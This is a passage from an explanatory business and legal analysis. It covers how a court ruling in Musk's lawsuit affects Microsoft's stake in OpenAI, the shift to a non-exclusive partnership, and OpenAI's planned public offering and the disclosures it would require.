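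These changes had obvious commercial reasons. OpenAI needed more computing power than one supplier could easily provide, and many potential customers kept their data on other companies' clouds. Microsoft had complained of having to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Legal risk may also have played a part, because a non-exclusive agreement is easier to defend against an antitrust claim. It gives a court less reason to restrict future conduct, although a plaintiff can still seek damages for the years when the exclusive terms applied.

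Microsoft's share of OpenAI also shrank without a court order, from roughly 27% to about 23% in the year to late 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's share fell from 26% to about 22.5% over the same period. Both fell by almost the same proportion, as would be expected if OpenAI had issued new shares to other investors. Microsoft's smaller stake was still worth much more than its original one, because OpenAI's valuation had grown faster than the stake had shrunk.

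The ruling protected the partnership but could not guarantee Microsoft a return on it. That depended mainly on factors such as whether OpenAI could keep growing, pay its enormous computing bills and keep buying from Azure. Seetharaman and colleagues reported that a Microsoft executive testified the company had spent more than $100 billion on the partnership, about four times the largest sum Musk's expert wanted from Microsoft.

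### OpenAI's plan to go public

Ives argued that the ruling brought relief for OpenAI's IPO, and the case for relief is strongest there. Seetharaman and colleagues wrote that the verdict simplified the path to an offering that could value OpenAI at $1 trillion. A company can sell shares while being sued for money if it discloses the suit, but selling them is much harder when a court might turn the company back into a charity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported three days after the verdict that OpenAI remained on track for one of the largest offerings in history.

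Microsoft would benefit from an OpenAI IPO as a shareholder. Its stake would have a daily market price, and it could sell some of its shares after any period in which existing investors have agreed not to sell. At a valuation of $1 trillion, 23% of OpenAI would be worth about $230 billion.

But this relief came almost entirely from the survival of the restructuring, rather than the dismissal of the aiding and abetting claim against Microsoft. If the court had left OpenAI's structure alone and ordered Microsoft to pay $25 billion, the IPO could probably have gone ahead, and Microsoft could have afforded the payment. If the court had instead cleared Microsoft and unwound the restructuring, Microsoft would have kept its money but lost the stock it hoped to see publicly traded.

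American securities rules require a company selling shares to the public to describe its important pending lawsuits in the prospectus. Because of the dismissal, OpenAI could report that it had won at trial on the claims that threatened its structure, but it would still have to consider disclosing Musk's appeal and the antitrust claims, one of which challenges Microsoft's ownership of OpenAI shares.
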